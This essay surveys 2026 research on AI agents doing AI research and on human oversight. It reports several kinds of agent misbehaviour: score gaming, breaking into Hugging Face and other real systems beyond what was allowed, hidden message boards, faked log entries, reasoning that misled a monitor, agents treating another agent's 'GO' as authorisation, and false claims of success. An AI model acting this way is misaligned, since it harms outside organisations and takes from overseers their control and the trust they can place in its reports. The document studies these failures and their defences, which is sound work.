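The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers is better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% in five days. The agents worked 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

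The comparison's design favours the agents. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total, and they tuned existing methods instead of inventing new ones. The agents could also submit unlimited answers to the scoring server. Some used the scores to work out hidden answers, a form of score gaming that none of the researchers had predicted.

People chose the problem, designed the scoring and gave each agent a different starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on the same few approaches and ended with a lower score. More detailed guidance seemed to make them perform worse. In informal trials, agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of research steps rushed into full-scale training before testing whether an idea made sense.

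The methods worked less reliably outside the original experiment. The best one also worked on mathematics and programming problems, but another worked only on mathematics. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it added half a point, which could easily be chance. That method had recovered 78% of the original gap, compared with 97% for the best one, so the trial does not show whether the best one would have transferred. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out the larger model's knowledge.

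In an August follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) listed ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deceiving users, agreeing with their false beliefs or revealing private information. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 trained a small model to behave better. A separate program scored every method on three to five benchmarks and rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's scores and perfect ones. For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, but none of those became a reported result.

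For comparison, 28 safety researchers, with an average of two and a half years' experience, each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers earned $150.

This contest was also uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could test a method, change it and try again, but the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the scores. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities. A researcher who learned that an idea had harmed the model's mathematics might have been able to fix it quickly.

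The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably raised it. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top method would look about 8 points better than it was. The gains on the unseen benchmark suggest that luck was not the main reason for the agents' success, but they don't show how large the lead over the researchers really was.

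Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and 30 without one. The two groups did about equally well, so the agents seem to have gained little from a person's first idea. They still relied on human research, because both groups began by reading the published literature. Of the agents' methods for addressing the habit of agreeing with users' false beliefs, 98% followed one published approach.

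In another trial, a small example of a weaker model helping to improve a stronger one, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the trained model had closed 65% of the safety gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. But the agent had worked to raise the model's score on that same audit, which covered only the ten known problems. Agents cannot work on a problem in this way until someone has noticed it and found a way to measure it.

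### Problems without a score

Much research starts before anyone knows what to measure. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on such work, using questions from two unpublished papers. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model normally receives. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate budget for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

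The agents did all the engineering the research required. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced two complete papers, although 9 of the 11 project collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

Both agents began with sensible ideas, similar to those the authors had tried early on, but gave up on them too easily. One planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The other ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, mostly with small or artificial tests, and never changed course in the days that remained. It then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this inference "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

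The agents could also consult an AI reviewer, which rejected every draft and found many of the flaws the authors later pointed out. But it listed the serious flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, although that agent used up its budget in just over two days.

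The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Some of the project's leaders had already argued that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to come soon. The study did not test human researchers under the same six-day limit, and the original authors had spent months on their papers. The rejections therefore show that the agents fell short of the conference's standard, but not that a person would have done better in a week.

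Agents built on 2025 models made cruder mistakes. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to take machine-learning research from an idea to a finished paper, three of which failed. In one attempt, the agent treated a slow training run as a fault and replaced the planned method with a simpler one that no longer tested the original idea. Agents also went ahead with a comparison even though the standard method performed 95% below its established level, which made the comparison meaningless. The fourth attempt led to a paper at a conference that required AI systems as first authors, but nobody flagged that some of the output was degenerate until a person stepped in.

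Trehan and Chopra's agents often announced success when they had failed. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested honestly reported negative results, but hedged them so heavily that the graders struggled to tell what the agents had found. Better models or different instructions could explain this difference. In both studies, the agents misjudged what their evidence showed.

In all these projects, people chose or approved the problem. They also had to recognise wrong results that no score could reveal, such as the degenerate output. Where there was a score, they had to know what it left out. For example, a model that refuses to answer anything never deceives anyone, so a developer who wants an honest model also has to check that it remains useful. The studies are better evidence that agents lack this judgement than that people reliably supply it.

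### Comparing single decisions

Anthropic compared Claude's research judgement with that of its own staff. It searched the records of research sessions for moments when a researcher had taken a detour, and found 129. Claude saw only the work up to each moment and suggested a next step. A second Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. In April 2026, Mythos Preview's suggestion was judged better 64% of the time, up from 51% for Opus 4.5 the previous November.

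Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so the 64% does not mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. As a check, Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

The two figures have to be read together, and how to combine them depends on how often researchers go astray. If that happens in a share *q* of their decisions, the model's suggestion is better in

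0.64 × *q* + 0.20 × (1 − *q*)

of all cases. With *q* at a quarter, the model wins 31% of the time. It wins more than half the time only if researchers go astray in more than 68% of their decisions, which seems unlikely for competent people. This is a rough guide, because the 20% is for Anthropic's models in general, not for Mythos Preview alone, and many decisions are neither clearly good nor clearly bad. The judge was also a Claude model, and nobody followed the suggestions to see where they led.

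The result does suggest that researchers could use the model for second opinions. When a researcher is on a detour, the model's idea would be better than their own more often than not. But people on a detour often don't know it, and a researcher who always took the model's advice would also abandon many good decisions.

### Whether models will acquire judgement

Anthropic replies that "research taste" may be another skill that models lack at first and later acquire, as they did with explaining why a joke is funny. At moments when researchers had gone astray, Claude's win rate rose by 13 percentage points in five months. Its success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, although a Claude model judged which attempts succeeded. Anthropic also argues that great ideas are rare in AI and that most progress comes from scaling something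 up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, agents could greatly speed up research even while people still chose its direction.

Agents may also need less judgement than people because they can try more ideas. A person with time for three experiments has to choose them well, while a team of agents that can run 300 can find out which ones work. Wen and colleagues suggest that variety might matter more than taste. This is plausible when a score can identify a good result and there are enough chips to run the experiments. Trying many ideas helps less with questions like those Kirgis and colleagues set, which nobody can score reliably.

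An AI reviewer that could tell good research from bad might provide the missing score, and developers could then train agents to raise that score. The AI reviewer in that study rejected both papers, but both deserved rejection, so the result does not show whether it recognised poor work or would have rejected good papers too.

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that building better AI may not depend much on the open-ended research they tested. They plan to repeat the test on more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. They have been unable to test Anthropic's strongest model because the company deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. If newer agents produce papers that the original authors would accept, that would be much stronger evidence of judgement than another gain on a problem with a fixed score.

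### More code than people can read

Even someone with excellent judgement needs time to use it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling engineers' output with AI. The company measured output by counting pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect.

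Output per developer had doubled by April 2026. The number of developers had grown too, so the total number of changes was 3.1 times its level in early 2025. The number of reviewers was only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load on each had doubled.

| Share of proposed changes | Before the increase | After the increase |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed the change | 89% | 68% |
| A reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
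| People approved the change without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI system reviewed the change | about 19% | about 84% |

Before the increase, 11 of every 100 changes had no human reviewer. Afterwards there were 310 changes for every 100 before, and about 99 of those 310 had no human reviewer, nine times as many as before. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

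Code quality did not visibly fall. The share of changes that undid earlier ones declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The lost reviews may not have been catching many serious faults. But developers undo a change only after someone notices a problem, and these measures miss code that works today but will be hard to maintain. He and his colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality. Their evidence also comes from one company, which was unusually enthusiastic about AI.

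Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck in its work, and it now has Claude check every proposed change. It estimates that these checks would have caught about a third of the bugs that its engineers missed and that led to past incidents on its claude.ai website. But the estimate does not account for false alarms, and a Claude model that reviews another Claude model's code may share its blind spots.

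*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a debate between developers who see human review as the obstacle to faster software development and those who want humans to remain accountable at every step. It warns that the growing review load can lead to fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. StrongDM, a software company, has told its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans".

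### Trusting the machine too much

More time would not solve the whole problem, because people tend to accept a machine's answer even when they could check it themselves. Psychologists call this automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor the instruments in a simple flight simulator. Some had a computer aid that usually alerted them to important events but occasionally missed one. These students noticed only 59% of the events the aid missed, while students without the aid noticed 97% of the same events.

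Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists mammograms with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. When the rating was correct, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%.

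Automation bias could explain some of the silent approvals that He and colleagues found, but so could a shortage of time. They cite warnings in earlier research that people rely too much on automation when they cannot keep up with what they supervise, so a shortage of time may make automation bias worse.

Staying alert also becomes harder as AI improves. If a developer reviews 100 changes a week and 1% contain a serious fault, there is about one fault a week to find. If the rate falls to 0.1%, a fault appears about every ten weeks, and a developer who approves every change without reading it is almost always right. Airport screeners have a similar problem, so some X-ray machines insert fake images of weapons to keep them alert and measure how many they catch. A software company could test its reviewers by planting known faults in the code, as long as it removed them before release.

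Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm by giving false assurance. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the job these policies give them. An agency can then justify using a flawed algorithm by saying that a person will catch its mistakes, and blame that person when they don't. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people approved about half of all changes without comment, and those approvals would have satisfied a rule requiring human approval.

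Green wants algorithms to be supervised, but he proposes that an agency should first have to show that an algorithm is suitable and that the planned oversight works, then submit its case to public review. The Swedish mammography trial provides some of the evidence he asks for, because it tested radiologists and AI working together instead of assuming that the radiologists would catch the AI's mistakes. His argument is much stronger against a rule that only requires a person to be present than against supervision that has passed such a test.

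### When a person and an AI do worse together

Adding a human reviewer can make the result worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

People and AI together tended to do best where people alone were better than the AI. In one experiment, people identified birds in photographs with 81% accuracy, an AI system with 73%, and the two together with 90%. In another, people distinguished real hotel reviews from fake ones with 55% accuracy, an AI system with 73%, and the two together with 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. People who are good at a task are probably also better at telling when to trust the AI.

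A short calculation shows how much a reviewer's own mistakes matter. Suppose an AI system is right with probability *p*. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers, but also changes a share *s* of its right answers to wrong ones. Together they are right with probability

*p* × (1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*) × *c*

and the reviewer improves on the AI alone only if

*s* < *c* × (1 − *p*) / *p*

For a reviewer who corrects half of the AI's wrong answers, the limits are as follows.

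| AI alone is right | Share of right answers the reviewer can spoil before doing net harm |
|---|---|
| 70% | 21% |
| 90% | 5.6% |
| 99% | 0.5% |

A reviewer who spoils 3% of the right answers raises accuracy from 90% to 92.3% with the middle system, but lowers it from 99% to 96.5% with the best one. The reviewer's skill is the same in both cases, but the review does harm in the second because the AI is better.

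The calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, but they seldom are. A reviewer who sometimes rejects a harmless change but once prevents a disaster may be well worth having, even if average accuracy falls. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed generally measured average performance too, so they provide little evidence about rare disasters.

Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and most involved choosing between given answers. When people and AI created something together, such as a text or an image, the results suggested a gain, but there were too few such experiments to be sure. Later research is also mixed. In the medical trials, doctors with GPT-4 did worse than GPT-4 alone at diagnosis, but not at planning care. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2025), 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble developed product ideas, and one person with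 AI did about as well as two people without it. The experiment did not include AI working alone, so it cannot show what the person contributed.

### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers need enough time to form their own opinion, which usually means reviewing fewer things. He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, and to decide in advance which changes can take effect without a human reviewer. At the company they studied, reviewers wrote comments on about 65 of every 310 changes. Commenting on the 65 riskiest would probably have prevented more harm than commenting on whichever 65 someone happened to read closely.

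The reviewer also needs information from outside the system under review. Trehan and Chopra traced some false claims of success to AI evaluators that had read the agents' own reports instead of the raw results. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping one benchmark hidden from the agents. A person can get some of the same protection by writing down their own answer before seeing the AI's.

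Independent information is of little use to someone who cannot interpret it. Trehan and Chopra found that the person in the loop must know enough to reject an agent's simplified solution. The graders Kirgis and colleagues recruited could do this because they had spent months on the same questions, but few projects will have such experts. Employers may also need to give reviewers regular practice at the work itself, since doctors who get used to AI may lose some of their skill.

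Finally, a reviewer needs the power to refuse. The AI reviewer in Kirgis and colleagues' study rejected every draft, but the agents treated its verdict as advice and submitted their papers anyway. Human reviewers can end up in a similar position if their employer measures success by the number of changes that go through, because every refusal makes the figures look worse. They can refuse freely only if the employer accepts the resulting delays and does not penalise reviewers for them.

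## Why security work remains necessary

A reviewer's refusal has little effect if the agents can get around it. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, each disclosed that agents under test had acted against real people or organisations. Anyone who automates AI development has to keep agents within the systems they may use, protect the code, data and weights that go into the next model, and find and repair flaws in the software that everything runs on. AI already does much of this work. But in several of the 2026 incidents, people had set up the tests wrongly, had not switched on the monitors or had put off responding to an alarm.

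### Keeping agents inside the systems they may use

Developers usually run agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what a program can reach. An agent with no access can do little useful work, so people decide what to let through. OpenAI's agents, for example, could install software from a server the company ran for them, and that server could reach the internet.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents used this software server to leave one another messages and later to reach outside systems. On 12 May, during training, an agent that could not find a file left a note asking other agents for it. Two months later, during tests of hacking skill, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report shows that staff had several earlier chances to stop them.

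| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged notes and reached the internet during training | An internal team saw some of this, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how much the agents were communicating |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | On-call staff traced an alert to the hacking test and advised that the run need not stop |
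| 4–7 July | Overloaded the software server until it failed | Security staff found that agents had gained administrator rights, rebuilt the server and resumed the tests |
| 8 July | Set up a new message board and reached the internet again | OpenAI did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion, without knowing whose agents they were |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | Staff followed up an alert, stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |

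Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the new message board between 8 and 13 July. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Most of them used an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

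The attack grew out of score gaming. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden code as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of those 198 were impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the codes without breaking into anything, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how agents obtained the codes, so the attack could not have raised any agent's score.

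A sandbox that almost always works may not be enough when a company runs many agents. Suppose each agent has a one-in-10,000 chance of finding a way out. Among 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. If the agents can leave each other messages, one that succeeds can tell the others how to get out.

OpenAI already used AI monitors that read an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, to look for signs of misbehaviour, but it had not run them on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also found that models can be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they run with the instructions and control software that customers get. Both results come from OpenAI's own tests after the event, when it knew what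 to look for. The company had left some safeguards off on purpose to measure what the models could do without them, but a monitor that only watches would not have spoiled that measurement.

More human control would not necessarily have helped on 27 June, when the monitoring tool gave a correct warning and the people on call let the run continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs. Besides pausing some of its training, the company now requires staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It eventually wants software to shut down severe cases automatically. People would still define what counts as severe and decide when a run may restart. It makes sense to automate stopping runs before automating restarts, because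 a false alarm wastes some computing time while a missed threat can harm outsiders.

Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The agents' own behaviour matters too. Some agents recognised that others were attacking real systems and refused to take part. One hesitated for the same reason, but went ahead when another agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. OpenAI is now training models to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them, and to stop when a task is impossible.

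### Tests that people had set up wrongly

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations in six of those runs. Claude did not have to escape from anything, because the test machines were online, although its instructions described a fictional target and said that it had no internet access. Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the tests, had misunderstood each other about internet access without noticing.

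In the most serious case, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, it published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before the package registry's automatic defences removed it. Anthropic began its search on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. It found the three cases by the next day and published its account on 30 July. The two victims Anthropic had managed to contact by then had not detected the intrusions.

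The search had missed a fourth case. It dated from January, and Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. People had therefore been running misconfigured tests for about six months before anyone noticed.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, largely because Claude kept writing in its reasoning that the internet was simulated. Further experiments made that reasoning look less trustworthy. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that were shown single pieces of the evidence were much more likely to recognise a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the test. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the targets were real and let the model continue from there, it kept attacking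 until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the model's reasoning as biased and its behaviour as reckless.

One encouraging result in the July account was that Anthropic's newest research model stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real. But when Anthropic reran the test from points in the record of that run, the model usually carried on, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Better-behaved models could still reduce the danger. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how well those figures predict behaviour on the real internet.

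AISI noticed its own incident sooner. The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July, according to the institute's technical paper, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes on his blog. On 28 July, AISI's security team spotted unusual data leaving its research systems and contained the incident within about an hour. The institute had run its hacking tests 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Scientific American reports that 17 of the actions came from Mythos 5 and two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol.

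In the sequence that worried AISI most, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code past the maintainer of a real software project, the person who decides what goes into it. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that the agents had harmed anyone. Here a person in the loop prevented damage, but one maintainer's decision does not show how many others would have noticed the malicious code.

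Some of the remedies need neither AI nor much human judgement. A small program on each test machine could keep trying to contact an outside address and stop the test if it succeeded. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand, watching the logs as the tests ran, or telling Claude which systems were off limits could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. But somebody has to be responsible for each of these steps, and when two companies share a test, each may assume the other has taken them.

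The known incidents are probably not the only ones. In early September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German-language wiki and other sites. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI had chosen not to disclose this until Reuters reported it.

### Records that nobody has time to read

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work. At one minute each, one person would need about 4,000 working years to read them, and a minute is far too short to review runs like those in the four incidents, which each lasted between 10 and 34 hours. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access. Those would still take one person 77 working years at the same speed, so Claude reviewed them. It found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

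Supervision on this scale needs AI, but AI supervisors make mistakes too. An AI agent ran the July search that missed the fourth incident. Anthropic then tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Another type, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the malicious package, because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated.

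OpenAI recommends several overlapping, independent controls. Suppose a dangerous run has a 1 in 10 chance of getting past each of three checks. If the checks fail independently, its chance of getting past all three is 1 in 1,000. If all three rely on the model's own account of what it is doing, one convincing account can get the run past all of them, and the chance could be as high as 1 in 10. A check on network traffic, like the one that alerted AISI, does not depend on what the model writes.

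Wijk and colleagues also had to rely on AI to investigate. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also found a way to fake parts of their own records. About 7% of the transcripts contained such fakes, although all the fakes the investigators saw were small trials. The investigators' own judgement still made a difference, because they noticed gaps in the data and OpenAI then gave them a fuller set.

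OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and agreed its subject matter with the investigators. The agreement left out the earlier incidents in training and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. METR wants later investigations to go further. It says, according to The Decoder, that finding the root causes would require investigators to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

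### Protecting what goes into the next model

A new model depends on its developer's training code and data, and often on an earlier model's weights. Someone who alters any of these can alter the new model, and someone who copies the weights can run the earlier model without the developer's safeguards. To detect tampering, a developer can record a fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file's contents, for every approved file. If the contents change, the fingerprint almost certainly changes. A program can check millions of files before training starts, but a person still has to decide which version to approve. Fingerprints also cannot help detect a problem that was already in a file when it was approved, such as a hidden trait that a teacher model has passed on in harmless-looking data.

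During the July tests, OpenAI's agents tampered with a component that other programs relied on by putting their own software on the company's server under the name of an approved test program. OpenAI confirmed that the substitution had worked but found no evidence that any other task had run the altered program. The agent responsible was trying to pass its own test. If agents could do the same to training software, they could change a successor without anyone's approval.

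Poor containment may also have affected the attacking model through its training, which took place during the weeks when agents had an unauthorised message board and internet access. OpenAI found that, during a training run that contributed to the model, agents tried more often to probe forbidden systems and share information with each other. Training reinforced the probing, and the company thinks this may have made the model more likely to do similar things in July. So a security failure in one round of training can affect how the next model behaves, even if engineers have already fixed the original hole.

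An agent can also make a later one more capable without any change to either model's weights. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the software server, and used them to regain administrator access. Cleaning up after an incident therefore includes closing the route the agents used and finding everything they stored.

OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had shut down all work with the model family responsible and locked down the weights. Six days later, it found another version still running. The company moved the weights to restricted storage, deleted the copies in their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. To avoid overlooking a model, developers need an accurate list of their models and where each one is running. Software can keep this list, as long as researchers cannot start a model without adding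 it.

Hugging Face needed to check for tampering because many developers build on the models and data it hosts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found no sign of tampering with its public models or datasets and verified that its published software was clean. But OpenAI's agents had copied some private test data into a public dataset. If a future model trains on that data, its score on the test will look better than it should.

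Human attackers have also targeted the organisations that check AI. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and used a substantial amount of its credit for running public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. An evaluator with access to several developers' secrets is an attractive target, so giving outside evaluators more access also creates more places to protect.

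### Finding flaws and repairing them

AI has made finding security flaws much faster. Anthropic's Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software during the first weeks of the Glasswing project. Anthropic says the bottleneck has already moved from finding flaws to repairing them quickly enough. The ten thousand figure does not show how many of these flaws have been repaired or how long the repairs took.

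A repair protects users only after a maintainer has confirmed that the flaw is real, changed the code without breaking something else and released a new version, and the users have installed it. Suppose a project receives 15 valid reports a month and its maintainers can repair 20. AI then raises the number of reports to 60 and doubles the number of repairs to 40. The backlog now grows by 20 a month and reaches 240 after a year. An attacker with a similar model could find the same flaws before they are repaired. The software might still end up safer in the long run, because old flaws eventually run out if new code does not add too many.

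AI can also do much of the repair work, at least within one company. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer who supervised the work estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic also estimates that automated review would have stopped about a third of the flaws behind past claude.ai incidents before release.

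Independent projects have more trouble keeping up, because their maintainers have to judge changes from strangers and their AI agents. The maintainer in AISI's incident caught a malicious contribution, but a maintainer hurrying through hundreds of genuine repairs would have less time to spot one.

The attack on Hugging Face shows that a single repair can stop attackers only briefly. On 6 July, OpenAI reported a flaw in its software server to JFrog, the product's maker, and blocked the route the agents had used. Two days later, the agents were exploiting another, previously unknown flaw. On 19 July, they exploited a recent flaw in a machine's operating system, which had remained vulnerable even though the flaw was already public.

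OpenAI now uses its own models to look for weaknesses in its research systems, and it plans to have them attack its defences continuously. The models could find holes that human testers would miss, and find them again when a later change reopens them. But this requires agents that are good at getting through defences, the ability the July tests measured. People have to contain these agents at least as carefully as the ones in those tests, and decide which holes to fix first.

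The clearest example of AI helping with defence during an attack comes from Hugging Face. An AI system that sorts security alerts helped to detect the intrusion, and AI agents then analysed a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions in hours, a task that would normally take days. Staff closed the flaws that had let the attackers in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and reported the attack to the police.

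The commercial models that Hugging Face tried first refused to help, because the log contained real attack commands and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, and ran it on the company's own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an attack, though it does not want providers to drop their safeguards. Providers could also place fewer restrictions on investigators whose identities have been checked.

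Even fast analysis depends on someone responding to the alarm. The agents spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes on any day of the week.

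## Weighing speed against supervision

Security checks, code reviews and human approvals all take time. If better AI would bring better medicines, some patients will die while developers wait. Whether supervision is worth the delay depends on how much danger it removes.

### A break-even rule

Suppose supervision delays the benefits of better AI by *d* years and lowers the chance of a disaster by *r*. Let *L* be the loss from the disaster, measured in years of benefit, so that *L* = 50 means the disaster would be as bad as going without those benefits for 50 years. Supervision is then worth the delay if

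*r* × *L* > *d*

If *L* is 50, a one-year delay breaks even when it lowers the chance of disaster by 1/50, or 2 percentage points, for example from 10% to 8%. If *L* is 1,000, a reduction of 0.1 points is enough.

| Delay | Break-even reduction if *L* = 50 | Break-even reduction if *L* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 0.08 points | 0.004 points |
| Three months | 0.5 points | 0.025 points |
| One year | 2 points | 0.1 points |
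| Five years | 10 points | 0.5 points |

Nobody has measured any of these inputs. No experiment has compared AI development with and without human approval, so *d* is a guess. Economists' forecasts of AI's yearly effect on productivity differ more than twentyfold, so a year of benefit is a vague unit. *L* depends on which disaster people have in mind and how they value the lives of people not yet born. *r* is the hardest input to estimate because no such disaster has happened, which leaves no past rate for comparison. The incidents of 2026 show that poorly supervised agents can attack real systems, but not how likely such an attack is to grow into a catastrophe.

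Competitors also affect *r*. Suppose supervision would lower the chance of disaster by 2 percentage points if every developer adopted it, but there is a 50% chance that a rival without supervision builds the dangerous system first. The expected reduction is then only 1 point. A year's delay is no longer worthwhile if *L* is 50, though it is still clearly worthwhile if *L* is 1,000. If the delay lets a more reckless developer take the lead, *r* could be negative.

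### Counting everyone who might ever live

*L* becomes enormous for anyone who counts all possible future people. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars, and that each could support 10¹⁰ people. On those figures, every second of delay in settling it would lose more than ten trillion potential lives.

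Bostrom took this as an argument for caution rather than haste, because galaxies last for billions of years and any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. A utilitarian who wants as many good lives as possible should therefore accept a delay of over 10 million years to lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. In the break-even rule, this corresponds to an *L* of at least a billion years, since 1% of a billion is 10 million.

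The argument persuades only people who think that a life that never begins is a loss comparable to a death. It also leaves out other dangers people face while they wait, such as nuclear war. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs those dangers against the risk from AI. If other catastrophes have a 0.1% chance per year of ending civilisation, a year's delay has to lower the risk from AI by roughly 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile, however large *L* is. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, though he calls any such estimate very speculative.

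Bostrom acknowledged in 2003 that the answer changes for someone who cares only about people who exist now or will exist anyway. Such a person must weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk that people die of old age before the benefits arrive.

### Counting people alive today

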